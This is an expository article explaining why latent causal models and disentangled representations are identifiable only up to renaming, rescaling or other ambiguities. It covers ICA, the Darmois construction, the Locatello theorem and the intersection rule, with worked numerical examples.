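# Why latent causal models can be identified only up to graph isomorphism, and the limits of unsupervised disentanglement

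## What it means to identify a generative model

In statistics and machine learning, a generative model is a mathematical account of how a set of data came about. In many such models, some hidden quantities take values at random, and a function then turns those values into the recorded data. For a photograph of a car, the hidden quantities might be the type of object, its colour, its position and the lighting. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the function to a renderer in computer graphics, which takes these as inputs and produces the image. In genetics, the recorded data might be the activity levels of thousands of genes in a cell, and the hidden quantities a much smaller number of biological processes, each of which affects a group of genes.

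A generative model consists of a probability distribution p(z) over hidden quantities z, called latent factors, and a function f, called the decoder (much of the literature says "mixing function"). The decoder maps the latent factors to an observation x = f(z), sometimes with noise added. An encoder estimates the latent factors from an observation.

Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish two reasons for fitting these models, generation and understanding. Generation requires only a model that produces realistic new data. Understanding requires the right latent factors and the right decoder. For example, a biologist wants to know which processes are at work in the cell and has little use for realistic synthetic cells. Success at generation is weak evidence of understanding, because two models with quite different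 latent factors can produce exactly the same data. The theory of identifiability is about when this can happen.

### What the data can settle

An unsupervised learner is an algorithm that receives many observations x and no labels for the latent factors behind them. With enough observations it can work out how often each kind of x occurs, which is to say the distribution p(x). That distribution adds up the contributions of every latent value that could have produced x:

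p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

Very different choices of p(z) and p(x | z) can integrate to the same p(x). Training a variational autoencoder, a common type of neural network whose encoder and decoder are learned together, brings the model's p(x) close to that of the data. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) therefore call the other distributions it learns, including the one over the latent factors, "quite meaningless" without a further guarantee.

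The formal definition puts everything unknown about the model into a parameter θ, which may be a couple of numbers or an entire function, and writes P_θ for the resulting distribution of the observations. The model is identifiable, in the definition that Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, use, if the map from θ to P_θ is injective, meaning that no two parameter values share a distribution:

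P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂

Their example is a coin. If an ordinary coin lands heads with probability θ, the long-run share of heads is θ, so the model is identifiable. Now suppose the coin is a computer simulation. The program draws a number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then prints "heads" if z is above 0 and "tails" otherwise. The observer sees only the printout. Dividing z by σ does not change its sign, so

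P(heads) = P(z > 0) = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With μ = 1 and σ = 2 the program prints heads about 69% of the time. With μ = 3 and σ = 6 it does exactly the same, and so it does for infinitely many other pairs. A billion tosses would fix the ratio μ/σ to about four decimal places and leave the size of μ as unknown as it was before the first toss.

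The ratio μ/σ can be learned. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call parameter values observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution, and they call a function of the parameters identifiable if it is the same for all observationally equivalent values. So μ/σ and the sign of μ are identifiable, even though μ and σ are not.

The coin argument holds however the observer does the estimating. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of any estimation method. The definition compares exact distributions, which an observer would know only after infinitely many observations. So if a model is not identifiable, a larger dataset, a bigger network or a better optimiser will not help. But a proof that a model is identifiable does not guarantee that a particular training run on a particular dataset will find the right answer. Reizinger and colleagues criticise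 the existing theory because its results generally assume infinite data and fully converged training.

### Identifiable up to what

The failure in the coin model is mild, because setting σ = 1 by convention removes it. The theory uses equivalence relations to separate mild failures from serious ones. An equivalence relation, written ~, is a rule for treating different things as the same. Everything must be equivalent to itself; if a ~ b then b ~ a; and if a ~ b and b ~ c then a ~ c. The rule sorts things into equivalence classes, whose members are all equivalent to one another. For the coin, the natural rule treats (μ, σ) and (cμ, cσ) as the same for any positive number c, so there is one class for each value of μ/σ.

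A model is identifiable up to ~ if

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ ~ θ₂

The simulated coin is identifiable up to a common rescaling of μ and σ. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) sets the same condition for learned models of an environment, and adds that equivalent models should differ only in ways that preserve their meaning.

How informative such a result is depends on the relation ~. Every model is by definition identifiable up to observational equivalence, so that result is useless. Reizinger and colleagues give a less trivial example, in which a renderer could take colour as amounts of red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and value and produce identical images. If ~ allows any invertible recoding of the latent factors, the two descriptions are equivalent. But hue depends on the red, green and blue amounts together, so if ~ allows only a change of scale within each coordinate,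 the descriptions are not equivalent, and we cannot tell from the images which one the renderer used.

Much of the work on latent factors aims at this stricter relation. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes it as

Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j)) for every j

where Z* are the true factors, Z the learned ones, π a permutation of the labels and each ψ_j an invertible function of a single variable. Learned coordinate 1 might turn out to be true factor 3 on a different scale, perhaps upside down. Applying such a function to each factor separately is an elementwise reparametrisation. A looser target is to recover factors in blocks. A model might learn two coordinates that together fix an object's position, for instance, without either one being the horizontal or the vertical position.

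A representation that satisfies the equation above is disentangled, meaning each learned coordinate depends on exactly one true factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the intuition that a change in one factor should change one coordinate. In pictures of a coloured shape, making the shape larger should change the size coordinate but not the colour coordinate. If it changes both, the representation is entangled, even if it contains all the information needed to compute size and colour.

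Older papers used "disentanglement" to mean finding factors that are statistically independent of one another. Moran and Aragam say the definition changed because independence does not determine the factors. Locatello and colleagues proved that any model with independent latent factors has completely entangled alternatives with the same p(x).

### Causes among the latent factors

Independence also describes many real scenes poorly. In an example from Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, a picture that contains a sink is more likely to contain a mirror, yet someone could remove the mirror and leave the sink. Separate factors like these may depend on each other causally, and a structural causal model (SCM) is the usual way to describe this dependence. An SCM has one equation per variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct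 causes and its own independent noise.

Squires and Uhler (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning*, illustrate this with the weights of a family of mice. A coin flip decides whether both parents carry a genetic modification. The father weighs about 25 grams and the mother about 20, plus 2 grams each if they carry it. For the offspring,

offspring = ½ · (father + mother) + noise

Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph. Here the arrows run from the modification to each parent and from each parent to the offspring. This is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), meaning that its edges have a direction and no path along the arrows leads back to its start. The DAG shows which variables enter each equation, but not the numbers in the equations.

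An intervention replaces the equations of one or more variables and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose an edit to the offspring's genome reduces its weight by about 10 grams. Heavier parents still have heavier offspring, so this is a soft intervention, one that changes how a variable responds to its causes without removing the dependence. A perfect intervention cuts the variable off from all its causes. For example, the offspring's weight might come from a fixed distribution centred on 15 grams, whatever the parents weighed. A do-intervention is the extreme case, in which every offspring weighs exactly 15 grams. Squires and Uhler count perfect interventions as a special kind of soft one, but the narrower sense of "soft", in which some dependence remains, is more convenient here.

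Moran and Aragam argue that intervening on unobserved variables is often the natural description of an experiment. A drug given to a cell changes some internal process, and the microscope image changes only as a result. Each experiment produces its own dataset, or environment. The environments share a decoder and differ by interventions on the latent variables, and the experimenter often does not know which variable an intervention affected.

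### A small example

The smallest interesting case has two latent variables, one of which causes the other. Let

V1 = U1
V2 = 0.6 · V1 + 0.8 · U2

where U1 and U2 are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1. Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, V2 also has variance 1, and the correlation between V1 and V2 is 0.6. The observer never sees either variable. What arrives is x = f(V1, V2), for an unknown decoder f that is invertible, so that different latent pairs always give different observations. One can picture x as an image of two objects whose positions are V1 and V2. The observer does not know f or the number 0.6, nor whether there is an arrow between the variables at all.

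Here is how some interventions change the latent distribution.

| Environment | New equation | Mean of V1 | Mean of V2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | none | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Intervention on V1 | V1 = 2 + U1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Perfect intervention on V2 | V2 = 2 + U2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Soft intervention on V2 | V2 = 0.3 · V1 + 0.8 · U2 | 0 | 0 | about 0.35 |

If V1 and V2 were visible, the direction of the arrow would be easy to determine, because a shift in V1 changes V2, while a shift in V2 does not change V1. But the observer sees both variables only through f.

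### The claim in the title

Suppose the observer does as well as possible and ends up with the learned variables Z1 = 10 · V2 and Z2 = 2 · V1. The decoder that maps (Z1, Z2) to f(Z2/2, Z1/10) gives exactly the same observations as before, and the learned variables obey an SCM of their own:

Z2 = 2 · U1
Z1 = 3 · Z2 + 8 · U2

Any intervention on V2 corresponds to one on Z1, and any intervention on V1 to one on Z2, so the two models give the same distribution of observations in every environment in the table. The coefficient is 0.6 in one model and 3 in the other, and no experiment of this kind can determine which is right, because the units of a hidden variable are arbitrary.

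In the learned model, the arrow runs from Z2 to Z1, which is still from the true cause to the true effect. A graph isomorphism renames the variables and carries every arrow along with them, so identifying a model "up to graph isomorphism" determines which variable is the cause. Some labels remain undetermined when variables occupy the same place in the graph. For example, in the graph V1 → V3 ← V2, taken from *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023), V1 and V2 can't be told apart from the graph alone.

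The title makes two claims, and the firmer one is that the latent variables can always be renamed and rescaled unless someone supplies labels or units. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that no interventional data can remove this ambiguity. Rescaling here means applying any smooth invertible function, including a nonlinear one, to each variable.

The other claim is that identifying a model even up to graph isomorphism takes strong assumptions or interventions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues see "no hope" of doing so with one observational dataset and an unrestricted decoder, because many of the models that fit have latent factors that mix V1 and V2. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) achieves it with pairs of observations taken before and after a perfect intervention, given a dataset in which every latent variable is intervened on at some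 point. Squires and colleagues showed that even when the causal equations and the decoder are all linear, leaving a single latent variable without an intervention can make two different causal models indistinguishable.

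## How different latent factors produce the same data

Renaming and rescaling latent factors does little harm, because each learned variable still corresponds to one true variable. A spurious solution, which is a model that reproduces the data exactly but has latent factors that mix the true ones, is more serious. A biologist who used one might mistake a blend of two cell processes for a single process. The oldest of several ways to construct such a model is to rotate the factors, which works when they are Gaussian (normally distributed).

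### Rotating Gaussian factors

Factor analysis, a classical statistical method, treats the data as a linear mixture of independent standard normal factors. Without noise, the model is x = Az, where A is an unknown matrix of weights. In the simplest case A is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects z without changing its length. Hyvärinen and colleagues work out the density of x for n factors:

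p(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) · exp(−½‖Aᵀx‖²) · |det Aᵀ| = (2π)^(−n/2) · exp(−½‖x‖²)

The first expression is the standard rule for a change of variables, where Aᵀ maps x back to z. The second follows because an orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and has determinant 1 or −1. The second expression does not contain A, so the data contain no information about it.

Something similar happens for any A. If R is an orthogonal matrix,

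x = Az = (ARᵀ)(Rz)

and the rotated factors Rz are again independent standard normals. A model with weights ARᵀ therefore produces the same data as a model with weights A. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Variances and covariances determine a zero-mean normal distribution completely, and ten observed variables have 55 of them, while A has 100 entries. The 45 missing numbers are the angles that specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

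A nonlinear decoder f does not remove the rotation problem. For any rotation R, f(z) = f(Rᵀ(Rz)), so a decoder that first applies Rᵀ produces the same data from the rotated factors Rz. If the factors are standard normal, Rz has the same distribution as z, and the two models cannot be told apart from the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that many variational autoencoders have this problem because they assume standard normal latent factors.

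The two-object example has it too. The noise terms U1 and U2 are independent standard normals, and rotating them by 45° gives

W1 = (U1 − U2)/√2
W2 = (U1 + U2)/√2

In terms of W1 and W2, the positions of the two objects are

V1 = 0.71 · W1 + 0.71 · W2
V2 = −0.14 · W1 + 0.99 · W2

At least two causal models can produce the same images. In one, the position of the first object influences the position of the second. In the other, two independent factors with no arrow between them each move both objects.

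### Why non-Gaussian factors help a linear model

Independent component analysis (ICA) models the data as a linear mixture x = Az of independent factors z, and assumes that the factors are not Gaussian. A typical use is to separate the voices of several people talking at once, given recordings from several microphones.

The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) illustrates the idea with two factors that are uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives them mean 0 and variance 1. Plotted against each other, the factors fill a square. A linear mixture turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges point in the directions of the columns of the mixing matrix A, so one could read those directions off the plot. Two Gaussian factors would form a round cloud with no edges that would look the same after any rotation.

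Whitening rescales the mixed data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This turns the parallelogram back into a square, but tilted, and only the angle of tilt is still unknown. We cannot find this angle from correlations, because the coordinates are uncorrelated at every angle. However, they are independent only when the sides of the square are parallel to the axes. At 45°, for example, when one coordinate takes its largest value, √6, the other must be 0.

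Kurtosis makes the difference measurable. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3, which comes to 0 if y is normal. In the uniform example, the combination y = z1 cos θ + z2 sin θ has kurtosis

−1.2 · (cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ)

The excess kurtosis of y is −1.2 when y is one of the true factors and −0.6 at 45°. With Gaussian factors it would be 0 at every angle. A mixture of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so an algorithm can look for the true factors by searching for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian.

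A short calculation shows exactly where the Gaussian case goes wrong. Suppose that rotating the true factors z1 and z2 through an angle θ produces y1 and y2, and that these are independent as well. Let h1 and h2 be the logarithms of the densities of z1 and z2. The log density of the rotated pair is

log q(y1, y2) = h1(z1) + h2(z2)

where z1 = y1 cos θ + y2 sin θ and z2 = −y1 sin θ + y2 cos θ.

If y1 and y2 are independent, log q is a function of y1 plus a function of y2. Differentiating it once with respect to each must therefore give zero:

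sin θ cos θ · [h1″(z1) − h2″(z2)] = 0 for all z1 and z2

If sin θ cos θ = 0, then θ is a multiple of 90°, and the rotation only swaps the factors or flips their signs. Otherwise h1″ and h2″ must both equal the same constant everywhere, and the only densities whose logarithm has a constant second derivative are Gaussian. So a mixture of the factors can be mistaken for the true factors only if both are Gaussian. If only one is Gaussian, the other's second derivative varies, so mixtures can still be ruled out.

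*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) gives the argument for any number of factors. The argument requires smooth densities, but some densities, such as the uniform, have sharp edges. The paper smooths them by adding independent standard normal noise to every factor. A rotation leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged, and a non-Gaussian factor is still non-Gaussian after the noise is added, so the result for smooth densities extends to those that are not smooth.

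Linear ICA is therefore identifiable up to the order, sign and scale of the factors if at most one is Gaussian. If several are, it can still recover the non-Gaussian factors, but it leaves the Gaussian ones mixed, though only with each other. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s, although it became well known only after a 1994 paper by Comon.

### The Darmois construction

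All this depends on the decoder being linear. In 1952 Darmois described a way to turn almost any pair of observed variables into two independent ones. Let

y1 = F(x1) = P(X1 ≤ x1)
y2 = F(x2 | x1) = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1)

If x1 is a person's height and x2 their weight, then y1 is their height percentile and y2 is their weight percentile among people of the same height. Both percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1. Since y2 is uniform among people of any given height, it is independent of y1. The map from (x1, x2) to (y1, y2) is invertible as long as the densities are positive, and its inverse is a decoder that produces the data from two independent uniform factors, however the data really arose.

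Even data that linear ICA could separate have such an alternative. Let z1 and z2 be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observer record x1 = z1 + z2 and x2 = z2. When the sum is at most 1, the construction gives

y1 = ½ · (z1 + z2)²
y2 = z2 / (z1 + z2)

and a mirror-image formula covers sums above 1. True factors of (0.3, 0.2) become (0.125, 0.4). If z1 rises to 0.6 and z2 stays where it is, the result is (0.32, 0.25), so both of the new factors have moved. Yet y1 and y2 are exactly as independent and as uniform as z1 and z2. Linear ICA rules them out only because their decoder is not linear.

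The construction doesn't have to begin with x1, either. We could start from weight and take height percentiles among people of the same weight. Or we could compute a quantity from both, such as body mass index, and start from that. Each choice produces a different pair of independent factors. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an "absurd case", in which any observed variable could count as an independent component.

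If two microphones each pick up the same two voices, the raw signal from the first microphone would count as one of the recovered voices, at least if we ignore the order of the samples in time. Even knowing the exact distribution of each true factor would no longer rule out such solutions, because we can rescale y1 and y2 nonlinearly to give them any distributions we like.

Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, extended the construction to any number of variables. It replaces each variable in turn with its percentile among cases that agree on all the earlier variables. They showed that if the decoder can be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions. For example, mixing the observed variables linearly before applying the construction gives more of them.

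Lin's rough count of equations and unknowns, reported in the textbook by Hyvärinen and colleagues, helps explain why linearity matters. Near any point, a smooth decoder is approximately linear. With two factors of known scale, independence leaves one unknown angle at that point. A linear decoder has the same angle everywhere, so a second point can supply the missing equation. With a nonlinear decoder, the angle can differ at the second point, which adds another unknown.

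The construction also produces independent factors when the true ones are dependent, as Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, note. We can try this on V1 and V2, which have a correlation of 0.6. Starting from V1 gives

y1 = Φ(V1) = Φ(U1)
y2 = Φ((V2 − 0.6 · V1)/0.8) = Φ(U2)

which are the two noise terms, expressed as percentiles. Starting from V2 gives

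y1 = Φ(V2) = Φ(0.6 · U1 + 0.8 · U2)
y2 = Φ((V1 − 0.6 · V2)/0.8) = Φ(0.8 · U1 − 0.6 · U2)

Here each factor mixes both noise terms. The weights 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6 form an orthogonal matrix, so the two Darmois solutions in this example differ by the familiar ambiguity of Gaussian factors, though a change of scale makes this harder to see.

### Maps that preserve the distribution of the factors

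Rotating a standard normal distribution is a special case of a more general method. Let m be a measure-preserving map, which here means an invertible map from the space of latent factors to itself such that m(z) has the same distribution as z. Then f(m(z)) has the same distribution as f(z), so a model with the decoder f∘m (first apply m, then f) fits the data as well as the original. If m mixes the coordinates, the new model is a spurious solution. Buchholz and colleagues emphasise that a single such m works for every decoder f, provided the decoders can be arbitrary smooth invertible functions.

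There are many such maps. If two factors are uniform on a square, any smooth, invertible, area-preserving map of the square to itself keeps them uniform and independent. Buchholz and colleagues describe how to obtain these maps from flows that move points like an incompressible fluid. For example, we can rotate each point in a disc inside the square about the disc's centre, by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre and falls smoothly to zero at the rim. This swirl preserves area for any choice of disc and any such function of distance. The ambiguity therefore involves whole functions, whereas in linear factor analysis it was a finite list of angles.

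Unlike the Darmois construction, these measure-preserving maps also work when there are more observed variables than latent factors, because they act on the factors before the decoder does. An image, for example, may have thousands of pixels and only a handful of factors. The Darmois construction needs as many observed variables as factors, and *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) points out that it does not directly give a spurious solution when there are more.

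### The theorem on disentanglement

Locatello and colleagues used a measure-preserving map to prove that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible for arbitrary generative models. Their Theorem 1 concerns two or more independent factors with density p(z) = p(z1) · … · p(zd). It states that there are infinitely many invertible maps m for which

- m(z) has the same distribution as z, and
- ∂mᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero for every i and j, except possibly on a set of probability zero.

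The second condition means that a small change in any true factor changes all the new ones, so the two sets of factors are completely entangled.

The proof builds m in four steps:

1. Replace each factor zᵢ with its percentile Fᵢ(zᵢ), where Fᵢ is its cumulative distribution function. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each percentile, which turns them into independent standard normals.
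3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A with no zero entries. The results are again independent standard normals.
4. Undo the first two steps, by applying Φ and then Fᵢ⁻¹ to each coordinate. This restores the original distribution.

As a single formula,

m(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(A · Φ⁻¹(F(z))))

Only the third step mixes the coordinates. By the chain rule, ∂mᵢ/∂zⱼ is the matrix entry Aᵢⱼ multiplied by positive numbers from the other steps, so it is not zero. Infinitely many matrices A are suitable, and each gives a map of this kind.

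Two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 make a convenient example, since the first step leaves them as they are. If A is a rotation by 45°, the new factors are

ẑ1 = Φ((Φ⁻¹(z1) − Φ⁻¹(z2))/√2)
ẑ2 = Φ((Φ⁻¹(z1) + Φ⁻¹(z2))/√2)

Four points show what the map does.

| True factors | As normal values | After rotation | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
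| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.5, 0.97) |

Between the first row and the second, only z1 changes, but both new factors rise from 0.5 to 0.82.

We can also check directly that the new factors are still uniform. Write n for the pair of normal values before the rotation, so that An is the pair afterwards. The map multiplies small areas near a point by

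exp(½‖n‖² − ½‖An‖²) = 1

because a rotation does not change the length of n. Simply rotating the square by 45° would stand it on a corner, which linear ICA can detect. The steps before and after the rotation bend the result back into the original square.

Suppose an unsupervised method finds a representation r(x) that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. The model with factors ẑ = m(z) produces the same distribution of x, so the method would return the same r(x) if ẑ were the true factors. But r(x) is entangled with respect to ẑ, so the method must fail for at least one of the two models.

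Locatello and colleagues remark that the theorem "may not be surprising" to readers who know the literature on causality and ICA, and they cite Hyvärinen and Pajunen for similar results. They consider the explicit construction of completely entangled factors to be new. They also note that the result is intuitive for Gaussian factors but also holds for distributions that a rotation would change, such as the uniform distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues later described the result as a slight variation on the Darmois construction. The theorem applied mostly old mathematics to the definition of disentanglement that machine learning researchers were using.

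### What the theorem covers

The theorem assumes independent factors. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors, and Gresele and colleagues observe that no fixed distribution over the factors is enough for identifiability when the samples are independent.

The two-object example shows how little it helps to know the distribution. Convert V1 and V2 into the noise terms U1 and U2, rotate those by 45°, and put the results back through the original causal equations. The new variables are

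V1′ = 1.24 · V1 − 0.88 · V2
V2′ = 0.88 · V1 + 0.18 · V2

Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. They satisfy

V2′ = 0.6 · V1′ + 0.8 · U2′

where U2′ is a standard normal variable independent of V1′. So suppose someone told the observer that there are two latent variables, that the first causes the second, and that the coefficient is 0.6. The observer still could not tell whether the latent variables were V1 and V2 or the mixtures V1′ and V2′. The true causal graph can be attached to the wrong variables.

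The theorem does not cover restricted classes of models. Its alternative model needs a decoder that undoes m and then applies f, and this decoder has to be in the class the observer considers. If f is linear and the factors are uniform, the alternative decoder is not linear, because m bends the square. The theorem therefore does not contradict the identifiability of linear ICA. Some restrictions on nonlinear decoders also exclude spurious solutions. Locatello and colleagues likewise say that real data may have structure that a method can exploit through inductive biases (assumptions built into the method), but that these assumptions have to match the data. Experiments had to determine whether the methods of the time had suitable ones.

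Gresele and colleagues argue that spurious solutions look fine-tuned. In the Darmois solution, for instance, the first observed variable depends on only one of the factors, and in the rotated solution, the decoder has to be adapted to the distribution of the true factors. Gresele and colleagues propose restricting the decoder to exclude such cases.

This objection is reasonable for the uniform example, where the alternative decoder must undo an elaborate bending of the square. It is much weaker for standard normal factors, where m is a rotation R. If the decoder is a neural network whose first layer multiplies z by a weight matrix W, replacing W with WRᵀ gives the decoder for the rotated factors. The new network fits the data equally well and has the same number of weights and the same sum of squared weights, so a standard penalty on large weights doesn't favour the true factors over the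 rotated ones either.

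## How to work out which models data cannot tell apart

Every spurious solution so far has combined a map that transforms the latent factors with a new decoder that undoes the map before producing the data. A restriction on the model can rule out such a solution by excluding either the distribution of the transformed factors or the new decoder. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, turned this into a general rule for working out what ambiguity remains.

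### The intersection rule

Let F be the set of decoders that a model class allows and P the set of latent distributions, and suppose that any decoder in F can be paired with any distribution in P. The rule uses two sets of invertible maps m from the latent space to itself.

- M(F) contains the maps that a change of decoder can absorb, which are those of the form m = f₂⁻¹∘f₁ for two decoders f₁ and f₂ in F.
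- M(P) contains the maps that turn some distribution in P into a distribution that is also in P.

The remaining ambiguity is the intersection, M(F) ∩ M(P).

The derivation is short if every decoder is invertible and all of them have the same set of possible outputs. Suppose that the models (f₁, P₁) and (f₂, P₂) produce the same distribution of data. Draw z from P₁ and compute m(z) = f₂⁻¹(f₁(z)). Then f₁(z) follows the data distribution, and f₂⁻¹ turns samples from that distribution into draws from P₂. So m turns P₁ into P₂, and it belongs to both sets.

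Conversely, any m in both sets equals f₂⁻¹∘f₁ for some pair of decoders and turns some P₁ into some P₂. Then f₂(m(z)) = f₁(z) for every z, so the models (f₁, P₁) and (f₂, P₂) produce the same data.

In the first of three standard cases, the decoders are linear and the factors are independent standard normals. M(F) consists of the invertible matrices. M(P) contains every map that preserves the standard normal distribution, including many nonlinear ones. Applying a matrix R to the factors gives them covariance RRᵀ, so R is in both sets only if RRᵀ = I. The ambiguity therefore consists of rotations and reflections.

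If the factors are instead independent and non-Gaussian, with unknown distributions, M(F) stays the same but M(P) changes. The only matrices that turn one such distribution into another reorder the factors and rescale them, possibly with a change of sign. Xi and Bloem-Reddy use this comparison to explain why textbooks list scale as an ambiguity of ICA but not of factor analysis. ICA leaves the distributions free, whereas factor analysis fixes the variance of each factor at 1, so doubling a factor gives a distribution outside P.

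When the decoder can be any smooth invertible function, M(F) contains every smooth map with a smooth inverse, so it imposes no useful restriction. For a fixed distribution of independent factors, the ambiguity therefore consists of all smooth measure-preserving maps. If the factor distributions can also vary, the ambiguity includes any change of scale applied to each factor separately as well.

The table applies the rule to four transformations of two factors.

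| Transformation | Linear decoder, standard normal factors | Linear decoder, independent non-Gaussian factors | Smooth decoder, independent factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the factors | remains | remains | remains |
| Double one factor | excluded: wrong variance | remains | remains if scales are free |
| Rotate by 45° | remains | excluded: factors become dependent | remains for standard normal factors |
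| Swirl that preserves the distribution | excluded: decoder not linear | excluded: decoder not linear | remains |

Data from several environments add more sets to the intersection, because the same map must work in every environment. In the two-object example, observational data cannot distinguish the mixtures V1′ and V2′ from V1 and V2. But in the environment where an intervention raises the mean of V1 to 2, V1′ has mean 1.41 and V2′ has mean 1.98. An intervention on V1′ alone would raise the mean of V2′ by only 0.6 · 1.41 = 0.85, and one on V2′ alone would not change V1′. Anyone who knows that the intervention targeted a single variable can therefore rule out this pair.

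Another pair survives:

V1″ = U2
V2″ = 0.6 · U2 + 0.8 · U1

The intervention adds 2 to U1, which raises the mean of V2″ to 1.6 and leaves V1″ unchanged, exactly as a soft intervention on V2″ would. But V1″ equals 1.25 · V2 − 0.75 · V1, so it still mixes the two positions.

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the model is for. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable if all equivalent models give the same output. Testing whether a latent factor is independent of some observed variable is identifiable under elementwise reparametrisation, since changing the scale of a variable does not create or remove dependence. Moving a factor by a fixed amount and generating a new image is not identifiable, because adding 1 to V1 moves the first object twice as far as adding 1 to Z2 = 2 · V1.

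### Noisy decoders

With a noisy decoder, the same latent value can produce different observations, so there is no inverse f₂⁻¹ to apply. Xi and Bloem-Reddy cover some simple cases, such as adding noise with a fixed, well-behaved distribution to the decoder's output. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, extend the rule to a wider class. They study the search for interpretable concepts in a neural network's internal activations, where the concepts are the latent factors and the activations are the observations.

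When observations are noisy, two models can fit the data equally well even though no invertible map turns one into the other. Suppose a concept has the value a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4. Value a produces the observation u two thirds of the time and v otherwise, while b always produces v. Overall, u and v are equally common. A second model has two equally likely values, one of which always produces u and the other v. Both models predict the same data, but no renaming of values turns probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 into 1/2 and 1/2. The source of v also differs: in the first model it is equally likely to have come from a or b, while in the second it has only one possible source.

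To exclude such cases, Squires and Ravikumar require every decoder in the class to apply an invertible function g to the concepts and then pass the result through a noise process that is the same for every decoder. Two different distributions before the noise must still be different after it. Two models with the same data distribution must then have the same distribution before the noise, so the argument for invertible decoders applies to that distribution, given some conditions on continuity and on which concept values can occur.

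Additive Gaussian noise with covariance Σ meets the requirement. The characteristic function of a distribution, which is the average of exp(i tᵀx), determines it completely, and adding independent noise multiplies characteristic functions:

φ_data(t) = φ_g(t) · exp(−½ tᵀΣt)

The last factor is never zero, so we can divide by it and recover φ_g. This works only if Σ is the same in every model. If Σ is unknown, a normal observation with variance 2 could be signal and noise with variance 1 each, or signal with variance 1.5 and noise with variance 0.5.

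The framework also covers Gaussian mixtures, where the latent factor is a cluster label and each cluster has its own normal distribution. The function g maps a label to the mean and covariance of its distribution, and the noise process draws a point from that distribution. The only invertible maps from a finite set of labels to itself are permutations, so the model is identifiable up to renaming the clusters. In linear ICA with factors of variance 1, both renaming the factors and reversing their signs preserve their variance and independence, although Squires and Ravikumar give renaming as the only remaining ambiguity.

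Sparse autoencoders are a more topical application. These networks represent each activation as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors from a long list. Different training runs on the same activations can find very different concepts. Suppose that at most s of d concepts are active at once, that every combination of up to s concepts can occur, and that any 2s of the concept vectors are linearly independent. Two different sparse combinations differ in at most 2s places, so they cannot produce the same activation, and the decoder is invertible on sparse inputs. Any map in M(F) must then be linear and send sparse combinations to sparse combinations. Squires and Ravikumar show that such a map can only rename and rescale the concepts. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce the linear independence condition. One can test it after training, but the exact test is intractable in general, so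 in practice one would use a sufficient condition that is easier to check.

Discrete data are harder because they have too few possible values to give each value of a continuous trait its own. A questionnaire with p yes-or-no questions, for example, has only 2ᵖ possible sets of answers. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) studies a model in which the probability of "yes" depends on a weighted sum of the traits. If the distribution of the traits is unrestricted, almost every choice of weights has arbitrarily close alternatives that produce exactly the same distribution of answers. But under regularity conditions, the equivalent choices differ by at most C · exp(−c(log p)²) for some constants C and c, apart from rotations of the traits. This bound shrinks faster than any power of 1/p, so with many questions the ambiguity may be too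 small to matter.

### What a prior can add

A Bayesian observer gives each model a prior probability and updates it in the light of the data D. For two models,

p(M1 | D) / p(M2 | D) = [p(M1) / p(M2)] · [p(D | M1) / p(D | M2)]

If two models have the same distribution of observations, their likelihood ratio equals 1 for every possible dataset. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds.

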